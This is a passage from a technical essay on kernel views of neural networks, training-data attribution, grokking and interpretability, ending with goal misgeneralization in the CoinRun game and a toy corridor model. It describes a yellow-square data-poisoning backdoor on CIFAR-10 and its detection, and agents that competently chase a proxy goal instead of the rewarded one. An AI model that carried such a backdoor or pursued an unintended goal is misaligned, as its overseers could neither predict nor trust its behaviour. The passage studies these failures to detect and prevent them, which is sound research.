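3. Estimate the effect of deleting each training example, using a standard approximation for logistic regression. The score depends on the kernel similarity between the example and the query, adjusted for overlap with the other examples. It also includes a factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the example's correct label, so examples that the network already classifies confidently score close to zero.
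4. Average the results over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data.
5. Shrink all the scores and set the small ones to zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on few examples.

Park and colleagues tested the scores by drawing 100 random halves of the training set and training five networks on each. For each test example, they added up the scores of the training examples in each half and checked whether the sums ranked the halves in the same order as the retrained networks' average outputs. On CIFAR-10 and a question-answering task called QNLI, TRAK could match datamodels, a method that fits its scores directly to the outputs of thousands of retrained networks, while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

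This might not have worked, because TRAK holds the kernel fixed when it estimates the effect of a deletion, while a network retrained on half of the data could develop different features. The result suggests that, on these tasks, networks trained on different halves end up with fairly similar kernels.

### Later tests of attribution

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that the linearization error can be as large as the influence TRAK is meant to measure. TRAK therefore doesn't preserve the exact ranking of training examples, but it does separate very influential examples from nearly irrelevant ones. Heavily compressing the gradients in the second step narrows this separation. According to the paper's bounds, compressing them 100-fold shrinks an example's score about 100-fold when the query is that same example, but only about 10-fold when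 the two are unrelated. The main theorems require fewer weights than training examples, so they don't cover the CIFAR-10 classifiers.

Testing attribution is also difficult, because retraining on the same data with a different random seed changes the outputs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) found that, for the median CIFAR-10 test image, this noise had 3.43 times the variance caused by changing the training subset. Averaging over five seeds, as Park and colleagues did, reduces the noise, but by the paper's formula even a perfect attribution method would then reach a correlation of only 1/√(1 + 3.43/5), or about 0.77. The corresponding limits are above 0.96 for BERT on QNLI and GPT-2 on a collection of Wikipedia text. Vary and colleagues can correct for the noise and reproduce the usual five-seed score with two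 to five times fewer retrainings, but the computation required still restricts such tests to small models.

This noise also limits how much the training data can explain about a real network's predictions. In an infinitely wide lazy network that starts with zero output, the data and the architecture determine every prediction, because the kernel is the same for every seed. In the CIFAR-10 networks, however, the seed accounts for more of the variation in a typical output than the choice of training subset does.

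Results for language models are mixed. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) compared attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased text and tracing facts. No method was best at everything, simpler baselines were sometimes competitive, and the results depended on how each task was set up. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports that the similarity between two examples' gradients is determined by the format of the answer rather than the content of the task. A history question and a chemistry question might have similar gradients because both ask for a single letter. That similarity could still correctly describe how training on one question affects the other, but it would not mean that the model had learned chemistry from history.

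In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) still call finding the most influential training data an open problem. They train the model briefly towards and away from a text it generated, then measure how the loss on each training example changes. This reverses the question of how training on each example affects the loss on the generated text. For very small steps, the kernel's symmetry justifies the reversal, because the inner product of two gradients is the same whichever of the two texts the model trains on.

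### Replacing a network with a kernel model

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, asked whether a kernel model can stand in for a trained classifier. They computed a simplified version of the empirical NTK after training, normalized so that each example has a similarity of 1 with itself. They then trained a linear classifier on each example's similarities to all the training examples. This surrogate was fitted to the original labels rather than the network's outputs, so it was not trained to imitate the network.

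Here, Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings of the test examples agree, one by the network's confidence in the correct class and the other by the surrogate's. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88, so the network and its surrogate put about 85% to 94% of pairs of examples in the same order. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, τ was 0.78 and the surrogate's accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points below the network's 93.1%. The surrogate therefore follows the network quite closely, but an explanation of its behavior doesn't always apply to the network.

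They also tested the kernel on poisoned data. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images a label of the attacker's choice, so the network learned to output that label for images with the square. They flagged a test image as poisoned if at least three of its five most similar training images were poisoned. When they measured similarity with the normalized kernel, 99.99% of the flagged images were poisoned, and the method caught all the poisoned images. When they used final-layer activations instead, 1.65% of the flagged images were poisoned, and the method caught about half of the poisoned images. So the kernel can contain information about the source of a behaviour that is hard to find in the final layer's activations.

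Engel and colleagues never saw a few training examples dominate a prediction. They warn that showing people only the highest-scoring images can mislead them, because those images contributed little compared with the bulk of the dataset. TRAK's final step, by contrast, assumes that few examples matter. The number that matter depends partly on the definition. Engel and colleagues measure contributions to a sum, while TRAK estimates the effects of deleting examples, and these can differ a lot, as the two-example calculation shows. Engel and colleagues also attribute the even spread to their normalization, since the unnormalized kernel spreads its scores less widely.

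Exact kernels are also slow to compute. The normalized kernel for ResNet18 took 389 hours, while a version with randomly compressed gradients took 1.1 hours.

### Looking for known features in the kernel

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested whether the kernel's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues match features that researchers already know a network uses. The networks were not lazy, and Lin computed the kernel after training. The method relies on the conjecture that kernel regression with this final kernel approximates the trained network, which holds in some experiments.

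In the first test, small networks had to reproduce 50 input features after passing them through a hidden layer of 10 or 40 neurons. A network with fewer neurons than features can represent features along overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. The kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the 50th, matching the number of features. An earlier drop separated the features the network could reconstruct from those it could not.

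The individual eigenvectors were harder to match to features. The loss gave some features more importance than others, and when Lin weighted the kernel as theory recommends, the leading eigenvectors matched only the most important ones. With a weaker weighting, they matched almost all 50. The sharp drop is therefore better evidence for the method than the one-to-one match, which depends on an adjustable weighting.

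The second test used a one-hidden-layer network that added two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. Researchers know that such a network solves the task with waves of different frequencies. Lin found two groups of 56 strong eigenvectors. The first group spanned the waves over a and over b, but separating the frequencies required a further rotation based on the structure of the inputs. The second group, which contained waves over the sum and the difference of a and b, appeared when the network suddenly began to generalize, a transition known as grokking.

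The first group was already present at the random starting weights. Lin explains this from the kernel's formula, in which the first layer's part contains the inner product of the two inputs. That product is zero unless the inputs have the same a or the same b. Since the architecture treats all numbers alike, the resulting patterns are approximately waves over a and waves over b.

These initial patterns would be a poor basis for the task. The value of a alone gives no information about a + b modulo 29, because every answer is equally likely until b is known, and the same holds for b. A lazily trained version of this network would therefore favour patterns that don't help with the answer. The example shows that kernel eigenfunctions can explain a lazy network's weakness before training begins, and that a recognizable feature in the final kernel may come from the architecture and the inputs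 rather than from learning.

Lin also tested Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, on 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories. For each of 14 grammatical properties of the model's predicted next word, Lin selected the best-matching kernel direction on half of the passages and tested it on the other half. The score was the probability that a random word with the property ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Kernel directions beat PCA directions from the model's activations on 13 of the 14 properties, but often by a small margin. For nouns, the kernel direction scored 0.994 and the PCA direction scored 0.964. Lin notes that the results are only correlational. An intervention on the model and a random baseline would make the results more convincing, as they would for probes and sparse autoencoders.

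### Domingos's claim

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that the sum over examples also describes networks trained in the rich regime. A kernel machine predicts by comparing the input with stored training examples and adding up the weighted similarities. If every trained network works this way, the usual view that deep learning discovers new representations looks doubtful, as Domingos concluded. He also argued that this makes networks much more interpretable, since their weights are a superposition of training examples.

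The derivation starts from the one-step rule, but with a kernel K_t that changes during training. For squared loss and gradient flow, adding up the changes over time gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ (yᵢ − f_t(xᵢ)) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt

Domingos defines the path kernel P(x, xᵢ) as the integral of K_t(x, xᵢ) over training. Multiplying and dividing each term by P gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) P(x, xᵢ)

where aᵢ(x) is the average error on example i, weighted by the kernel's value at each moment. This resembles the lazy formula, but the coefficient now depends on x.

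Suppose training has two phases of equal length, and the error on example 1 is 1 in the first phase and 0.1 in the second. Input A has a kernel value of 1 with this example in the first phase and 0 in the second, and input B has 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Both inputs have the same path kernel with example 1, because the path kernel doesn't take the error into account. But the example changes A's output ten times as much as B's, because the error was ten times as large when A's kernel value was 1.

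Domingos acknowledges that the coefficients depend on x, but says they play a similar role to ordinary example weights. I think this dependence makes the claim much weaker. If the coefficients can be any function of x, we can write almost any function as a kernel machine with just one training example, by setting a₁(x) to the desired change in output divided by P(x, x₁). Domingos also gives a version that includes the errors in the kernel and makes all the coefficients equal. But a kernel must be symmetric in its two inputs, and this similarity measure generally isn't.

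Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, also find the coefficients hard to interpret. They point out that the derivation actually shows that the network's rate of change at each moment is a kernel machine. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, show that ordinary training with N discrete steps produces exactly a sum of N kernel machines. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the formula to random batches of data and to Adam. Their version describes the average output, with an error proportional to the learning rate.

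These results make the formula more accurate, but they don't support the conclusion that networks fail to learn features, because the formula holds whether K_t stays fixed or changes completely. Guo and colleagues observed the kernel change during training until it reflected the classes in the data. That change is feature learning, described in terms of similarities between examples instead of activations.

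In lazy training, we can compute the kernel before training starts and use it to predict the result. We can compute the path kernel only after training, because it requires a record of the weights throughout the run. We can then use it to show that a network classified an image as a dog because of the image's similarity to certain training images, but not to explain why training made them similar.

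### Use for safety

The formula is exact for a lazy network, but a person may still be unable to understand it. Suppose a model has a million training examples, all pushing an output in the same direction, and the top 100 each contribute a thousand times the average. Those 100 account for only 10% of the total. Groups of examples would be easier to understand, but somebody has to choose the groups, and grouping by gradient similarity may sort examples by answer format more than by subject matter.

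These explanations are most useful after a behaviour has appeared. If a model gives a dangerous answer, attribution can suggest which training data to inspect or remove, and retraining without that data can test whether it was responsible. TRAK can separate strong influences from negligible ones, which may be enough for this even if its exact ranking is wrong.

Kernel-based explanations help less with predicting behaviour on an input nobody has thought of. The formula requires K(x, xᵢ), and therefore the gradient at the input x, but anyone who has x can run the network on it. In the yellow-square experiment, the kernel helped identify poisoned test images that were already available, but it wouldn't have helped anyone think of testing a yellow square.

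The formula makes one general prediction about unfamiliar inputs. If the gradient at x is orthogonal to every training gradient, all the kernel values are zero and a lazy network's output stays at f₀(x), whatever the training labels were. Safety examples in the training data would have no effect on the output for that input. In small experiments, Guo and colleagues found that gradients outside the span of the training gradients were a sign of failure on unfamiliar data. A monitor could check for such gradients as inputs arrive, but it could not predict which inputs will arrive.

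Eigenvectors could reveal some problems earlier, because computing them requires only the training data. If m training examples share a trigger and have kernel similarity s with one another because of it, they contribute a pattern with an eigenvalue of about m × s. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a yellow square on a tenth of them would give an eigenvalue of about 5,000 × s and might stand out. A trigger on 50 images would give about 50 × s, which more common patterns could easily hide.

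## What rich training builds, and whether it can be read

Modular addition is the standard test case for what rich training builds. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. With p = 12 this is clock arithmetic, so 9 + 5 gives 2. Researchers know in detail how some trained networks solve the task, and the task is simple enough that they can also derive what a lazily trained network would do with the same data.

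### The circuit for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon reached 100% accuracy on those pairs, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low at first, rising to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This is the delayed generalization, or grokking, that Lin also observed.

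When they reverse-engineered the trained network, they found that it places numbers on a circle and adds their angles:

1. The embedding table turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a few frequencies w. Each frequency is a whole multiple of 2π/113, so its wave repeats after 113 numbers.
2. The attention layer and the MLP (the transformer's block of ordinary neurons) multiply these values to get cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
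3. For each possible answer c, the output matrices combine the two results into cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up these cosines over all its frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

With a single frequency, the right answer would only barely beat two wrong answers, scoring 1 against their cos(2π/113), or 0.998. The network used five frequencies, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 2π/113. If all five waves count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.6, because no wrong answer is near the peak of all five waves.

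Several tests support this reading. The matrix that maps the 512 MLP neurons to the outputs consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's outputs with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other frequencies slightly improved it. These interventions show that the network uses the waves, which a probe alone could not establish.

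Once they knew the circuit, they could watch it form. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and again with only those five removed. Both measures changed steadily before test accuracy rose. In their account, the network first memorizes the training pairs, then builds the circuit alongside the memorized answers. Weight decay, which continually shrinks all the weights, then removes the memorized part. Test accuracy jumps during this last stage, after the circuit has formed.

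### What a lazy network would do with the same sums

Suppose an infinitely wide, fully connected network has one input unit for each value of a and one for each value of b. Its kernel then depends only on the number of positions in which two pairs (a, b) agree, and we can call its values k₀, k₁ and k₂ for zero, one and two matches.

An unseen pair (a, b) matches each training pair in at most one position. In the sum over training examples, every training pair therefore contributes its coefficient times k₀, and those that share a or b with the unseen pair contribute an extra (k₁ − k₀) times their coefficient. So the score of any answer c on an unseen pair is the sum of a term that depends only on a and a term that depends only on b.

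Scores of this form cannot solve modular addition. The lead of the right answer is its score minus the average score of all 113 answers, and it must be positive on every pair for the right answer to always score highest. If a is fixed and b runs through all its values, the right answer takes each of the 113 values once, so the a-part of its score averages to the a-part of a typical answer's score. The same holds for the b-part when b is fixed and a varies. The average lead over all 12,769 pairs is therefore exactly zero.

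Training pairs also get an extra term for matching themselves exactly, which is how the network memorizes them. The additive part helps fit them too. Under squared loss, with zero initial output, it gives the right answer an average lead of zero or more on the training pairs. Since the leads over all pairs add up to zero, the average lead on unseen pairs must be zero or less. This holds even if only one pair is missing from the training set, so more data would not help.

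With p = 2, the task is to decide whether a sum is odd (+1) or even (−1). Suppose the kernel is 1 for identical pairs, 0.25 for pairs that agree in one position and 0 otherwise. After training on 0 + 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, the coefficients are −1.71, 1.43 and 1.43. The prediction for 1 + 1 is 0.25 × 1.43 + 0.25 × 1.43 = 0.71, so the network wrongly classifies the sum as odd. This happens because a 1 in either position made the sum odd in training, and the kernel can only add the two effects.

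This derivation assumes an idealized network. A finite network's kernel is slightly random, and a network that uses one embedding table for both numbers could at least get the answer to 5 + 3 from the answer to 3 + 5. But neither difference produces the waves that the transformer learned.

A kernel learner could succeed if it had those waves to begin with, for example if its inputs were the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The inner product of the inputs for (a, b) and (a′, b′) would then be cos(w(a − a′)) + cos(w(b − b′)). A kernel that squares this inner product contains the term cos(w(a + b − a′ − b′)), which is largest when the two pairs have the same sum. Training on 20 + 30 would then raise the score of the answer 50 on 10 + 40. The eigenvectors that Lin saw emerge during grokking correspond to such terms. The lazy network has no way to acquire features that make equal sums similar.

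### Grokking as a passage from lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) that grokking happens when a network shifts from lazy to rich training within a single run. At first the network fits the training data with its initial features, much as kernel regression would, and generalizes badly. Later its features adapt to the task and test loss falls.

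They worked this out for a simpler problem than modular addition. The target is ½(β · x)², where x is a list of D random numbers and β is a fixed direction the network has to learn. The network averages many neurons, each of which applies a partly linear, partly quadratic function to its own weighted sum of the inputs. In one version of the model with D = 100, the starting kernel's eigenvalue is 0.01 for linear functions and only 0.0002 for quadratic ones. The target is quadratic, so learning it with this kernel takes about 5,000 examples. A network that learns features needs a number of examples proportional to D, because its neurons' weights can align with β, and anyone who inspected those weights after training could read off β.

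This suggests that grokking depends on the output scale, which determines how late the features change, and on kernel-target alignment, which determines how much they need to change. In the experiments, a larger output scale lengthened the delay before test loss fell, and a small enough one eliminated it. Grokking also depends on the amount of data, since even a feature-learning network fails to generalize with too little, and training and test loss fall together when there is a great deal.

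Kumar and colleagues trained a network on modular arithmetic and found that it grokked without weight decay, while its weights grew, although earlier theories had attributed grokking to weight decay. Nanda and colleagues, however, saw no grokking in their transformer without regularization. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) suggests how both results could occur. It describes a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution and a slow one that leads to the rich solution. In its account, weight decay can trigger or speed up the move between them. Without weight decay, the transition tends to come later and be less sharp.

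A model with four weights shows how weight decay can do this. Its output is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where β₁ = u₁² − v₁² and β₂ = u₂² − v₂², and all four weights start at the same large value. The true rule is y = x₁, and the only training example is x = (1, 0.5) with y = 1. Lazy training gives β = (0.8, 0.4), which fits the example exactly but predicts 0.4 instead of 0 for the input (0, 1).

Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. For given values of β₁ and β₂, the smallest sum the four weights can have is |β₁| + |β₂|. This is 1.2 for the lazy solution and 1 for β = (1, 0), the lowest of any solution that fits the example. A small amount of weight decay therefore moves the network slowly from (0.8, 0.4) to nearly (1, 0). The training error stays close to zero throughout, while the error on (0, 1) almost disappears.

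*Position* (2025), a paper on simple linear models of training, treats grokking as a special case of poor initialization. Changes that make training rich from the start, such as a smaller output multiplier, remove the delay in generalization. On this view, generalization depends on the features the network learns and does not require the delay.

### Feature learning before the jump in accuracy

Two papers from 2026 tested whether the early phase is strictly lazy and found that the hidden activations change well before test accuracy starts to rise. If the phase were strictly lazy, the activations would hardly change until then.

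Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, measured how well the final hidden activations separate the possible answers. They projected the activations onto random subspaces and found the smallest number of dimensions in which flat boundaries could still separate the answers at least half the time. A lower number indicates a better-organized representation. They trained MLPs and transformers on modular addition and two other tasks, and the number fell gradually in every case. Before test accuracy began to rise, the number had already dropped by about 20% to 80% of its total decline on training inputs, and by 5% to 50% on test inputs.

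They conclude that the final layer quickly learns to fit the training examples, while the representation beneath it improves slowly. This rules out a sudden switch from fixed features to learned ones, at least in these networks, but it is compatible with a weaker version of the earlier account, in which features change from the start but too slowly to help with unseen inputs. Where only 5% of the improvement on test inputs came early, the two accounts are hard to tell apart.

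Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, also found that features change throughout training in transformers learning modular addition. They raise a separate problem with using output scale as a control. Under squared loss and plain gradient descent, multiplying the output by α multiplies the weight updates by roughly α², so experimenters divide the learning rate by α² to compensate. But transformers usually train with AdamW, which rescales each gradient by its typical size, so α hardly affects the size of the updates. With α = 0.1, dividing by α² then makes both the learning rate and the weight decay applied at each step 100 times as high, and both changes speed up generalization.

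When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed, and a larger output scale led to faster generalization. This weakens the evidence from transformers for the lazy-to-rich account, but not the evidence from the polynomial experiments, which used plain gradient descent and squared loss.

Other comparisons have similar confounds. In the MLP runs on modular addition by Chou and colleagues, the version without grokking had an output scale 200 times smaller, but it also had a learning rate 20 times higher and trained on 60% of the pairs instead of 50%. Any of these changes could explain a difference between the two versions.

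Delayed generalization can also occur without better features. Chou and colleagues re-examined a known case of grokking on handwritten digits, in which a network started with much larger weights than usual and trained on only 1,000 images. Before test accuracy rose, the representation got worse, and a new linear classifier trained on the hidden activations became less accurate. They attribute the delay to a poorly adjusted final layer. With ordinary initial weights and more data, the delay and the damage to the representation disappeared.

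The gradual change is good for interpretability because a circuit can start to form long before it affects test accuracy, so measurements of the network's internals could reveal it early. The frequency-based measures for modular addition can be used only if someone already knows the circuit. The separability measure doesn't require that knowledge, but it shows only that the representation is improving, not which computation the network is learning.

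### Why learned circuits can be hard to read

Nanda and colleagues could read the modular-addition circuit partly because the underlying mathematics is well known. The waves stand out after a Fourier transform, which splits the network's weights into frequencies, but researchers had to think of applying one. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some other modular operations have no known formula like this, which makes their circuits hard to analyse exactly. It instead uses summary measures suited to each operation. A useful sign of progress for addition is that a few frequencies come to dominate, while for multiplication it is that the waves become mostly sines or mostly cosines.

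Networks trained on the same task can also learn different circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that one-layer MLPs use every available frequency, which would be 56 for p = 113, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. Changing the training settings can change the circuit too. The paper argues that all these circuits implement one abstract algorithm. If so, a description of the algorithm could carry over from one network to another even where a description of the neurons does not. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the waves emerge from random weights by a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which the parts of the network that happen to start in a favourable state come to dominate.

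Architecture also affects the form of the representation. Chou and colleagues found that, on the same tasks, the average activations for different answers became more similar in direction in MLPs and less similar in transformers. Both architectures learned to generalize, but someone looking for the same geometry in both would not find it.

The nonlinearity affects whether individual neurons are meaningful. Without one, a researcher could apply any rotation to the hidden activations and rotate the next layer's weights to match. The output and the total size of the weights would stay the same, so neither the loss nor weight decay would favour having one feature per neuron over spreading each feature across all the neurons. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so most rotations would change the output. This distinguishes individual neurons from other directions in activation space, although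 it doesn't guarantee that each neuron represents one feature. In the modular-addition transformer, most MLP neurons responded to a single frequency, which made the circuit easier to read.

Superposition, the use of overlapping directions to represent more features than there are neurons, works against this. For example, two neurons can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1, and reading along the other two gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. So the network recovers all three values correctly. When two features are active together at strength 1, reading along either one's direction gives 0.5 instead of 1.

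If each of the three features is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 0.03%, so the network can represent the third feature with little interference. But individual neurons become harder to interpret. If the first feature points along the first neuron, the second neuron is positive for the second feature and negative for the third, so its activity has no single meaning, even though the network represents each feature precisely. Rich training can favour this arrangement because the arrangement reduces the loss.

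Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover such overlapping features. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) list several reasons they may fail. Autoencoders trained with different data or settings can divide the same activations into different features, and a larger dictionary may split one feature into several. A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the network uses the features in its computation. Finally, the method assumes that each feature is a single direction, which may miss some structure. Their example is modular addition, where the network represents a number by its position on a circle, which takes two directions together. A list of separate sines and cosines would be accurate, but the reader would still have to work out that they form a circle.

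### Feature learning without generalization

Rich training can also build features that are useless on new data. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new examples, so a network can fit them only by memorizing. If the amount of feature learning indicated how useful the features are, it should differ between the two groups.

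For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the change in the kernel during training did not distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on shuffled ones. It did for a fully connected network learning staircase functions, which are sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ where each term builds on the one before. But multiplying the output by 100 removed the difference, while having little effect on the test error. A measure based on the last layer's activations also failed to separate true from shuffled labels. In one comparison with 20,000 training examples, the test loss was 0.0000002 with true labels and 6.4 with shuffled ones, so the networks had learned very different things.

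Göring and colleagues found that on staircase functions with more than about 1,000 examples, their networks had errors orders of magnitude lower than the corresponding kernels, which they attribute to feature learning. But they object to treating the amount of change as a measure of its value. Their work and the modular-addition results support the inference that rich training makes it possible for a network to build a circuit that its starting kernel lacks, but evidence of rich training doesn't show that the circuit generalizes or that anyone can read it.

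Sernau makes the more radical claim that infinitely wide networks can do without feature learning, but his optimizer experiment leaves much of the question open. He replaced only the MLPs in a six-layer transformer trained on web text, so the attention layers could presumably still learn features. His Adam-like kernel closely matched an MLP whose first layer was frozen. He did not show that it matched a fully trained MLP, and he left the test of his infinite-width prediction to future work. The result therefore explains why kernels did worse than networks with frozen features, but it is weaker evidence about the value of learning features.

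Modular addition also shows that a network can have useful features that training fails to select. Sernau's optimizer changes the coefficients in the sum over training examples but not the kernel. With the one-unit-per-number inputs above, the scores on unseen pairs would still be additive, so there would still be no reason to expect the right answer to score highest, however many useful waves the random neurons contain.

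## Unintended goals in lazy and in rich training

The circuit for modular addition gives correct answers on pairs outside the training data. A network can also fit every training example and then competently do the wrong thing on new inputs, because the examples did not distinguish what the designers wanted from something that happened to accompany it. Alignment researchers worry about this most in agents, which choose actions in an environment and train on a reward, a number that scores the results.

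### A coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, and the coin is at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and the agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. The game can generate endless different levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing one route.

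In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, each with a coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent still acts competently in a new environment, but it earns little reward because it appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. This differs from training on the wrong reward. If the designers had rewarded reaching the end of the level, an agent that skipped the coin would have scored highly, and the fault would lie in the reward. In CoinRun, the reward was right and the agents scored poorly on it. Goal misgeneralization also differs from incompetence. An agent that jumps into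 a saw misses the coin too, but it isn't heading anywhere in particular.

To make the last distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path: either the agent is pursuing some goal from a list of possible goals, or it is following a fixed rule that assigns an action to each observation. If reward is low and the path is more probable under the first explanation, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. They tested this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability that the agent was goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random because the start had moved. The calculation is impractical in large environments. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it does not require the agent to search internally for good actions, a kind of search the next section covers.

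How often an agent collects the coin is a poor measure of what it pursues, because the coin often lies on its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later rerun of the experiment, a trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline that cycled randomly through three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. The difference might come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

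Langosco and colleagues tested the agent's apparent goal more directly by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was present, with no discernible difference between the two cases. So the part that chose actions and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin, "move right" and "be at the wall" respectively.

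Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. In a maze task, however, agents trained with cheese in the top right corner kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was spread over quite a large region during training.

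In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that testing still can't provide adequate assurance of safety, because networks that perform equally well in training can compute their outputs in different ways and behave differently outside it.

### Two cues in a corridor

Lazy training may also cause such failures, even though it builds no new representations. The failure requires only that the network's output depend on the proxy, and a network may be sensitive to the proxy before training starts. The CoinRun results don't show whether feature learning is necessary, because Langosco and colleagues did not measure how far their agents' kernels or activations moved.

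Suppose an agent in a corridor moves right when its network's output is positive and left when it is negative. The network receives two inputs. The intended cue, x₁, is +1 if a coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The proxy, x₂, is +3 if the exit is to the right and −3 if it is to the left. During training, the coin and the exit are always on the same side, and the target output is +1 when they are to the right and −1 when they are to the left.

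If the output is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, it fits all the training data whenever β₁ + 3β₂ = 1. One solution is β = (1, 0), which follows the coin and ignores the exit. Lazy training with equal starting weights instead finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares, β = (0.1, 0.3). When the coin is to the right and the exit to the left, the output is

0.1 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8

so the agent walks to the exit, almost as decisively as it walked to the coin in training. It acts competently, earns no reward and heads for a recognizable place, although its kernel never changed.

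For the rich case we use the four-weight model from the previous section. It is a diagonal network, meaning a two-layer linear network in which each hidden neuron connects to only one input. As its starting weights shrink towards zero, training approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which here is β = (0, 1/3). With this solution, the output in the conflict is −1.

The stronger cue wins so completely because the weights grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to the strength of their input. By the time the growing weight for the exit has increased 1,000-fold, the corresponding weight for the coin has increased only tenfold. Woodworth and colleagues give a formula for starting weights of any size, from which we can calculate what happens between the two extremes:

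| Starting value of all four weights | β₁ (coin) | β₂ (exit) | Output when the cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.300 | −0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.324 | −0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.333 | −1.00 |

If we swap the strengths, giving the coin 3 and the exit 1, the lazy output becomes +0.8 and the rich output +1, so both agents go to the coin. In this example, the regime changes the size of the output but not which cue the agent follows.

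That conclusion depends on equal starting weights. If the coin's starting weights in the original version are four times as large as the exit's, the coin gets a 16-fold advantage, because the kernel multiplies each input's contribution by its squared starting weight. The lazy solution becomes β = (0.64, 0.12), the output in the conflict is +0.28, and the agent goes to the coin. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the relative sizes of the starting weights don't affect the rich limit, so the output there is still −1. With starting weights of 0.04 for the coin and 0.01 for the exit, the output is already −0.95. An initialization that happens to favour one cue, whether the intended cue or the proxy, can therefore make a lazy network follow that cue where a rich network wouldn't.

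Better data helps in both regimes. Adding one example with the coin to the right, the exit to the left and a target of +1 makes β = (1, 0) the only solution. But a lazy network may take a long time to reach it. If the cues conflict in one of every 50 training examples, the kernel's weaker eigenvalue is about 140 times smaller than the stronger one, so the network quickly learns a mixture that relies mostly on the exit and only much later learns to ignore it.

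### Cues that training has to build

Both cues in the corridor are inputs, so they are available from the start. Unlike training with a fixed kernel, rich training on real data can also build cues that were absent at initialization, as the modular-addition transformer built its waves. This matters when either the intended rule or the proxy requires such a cue.

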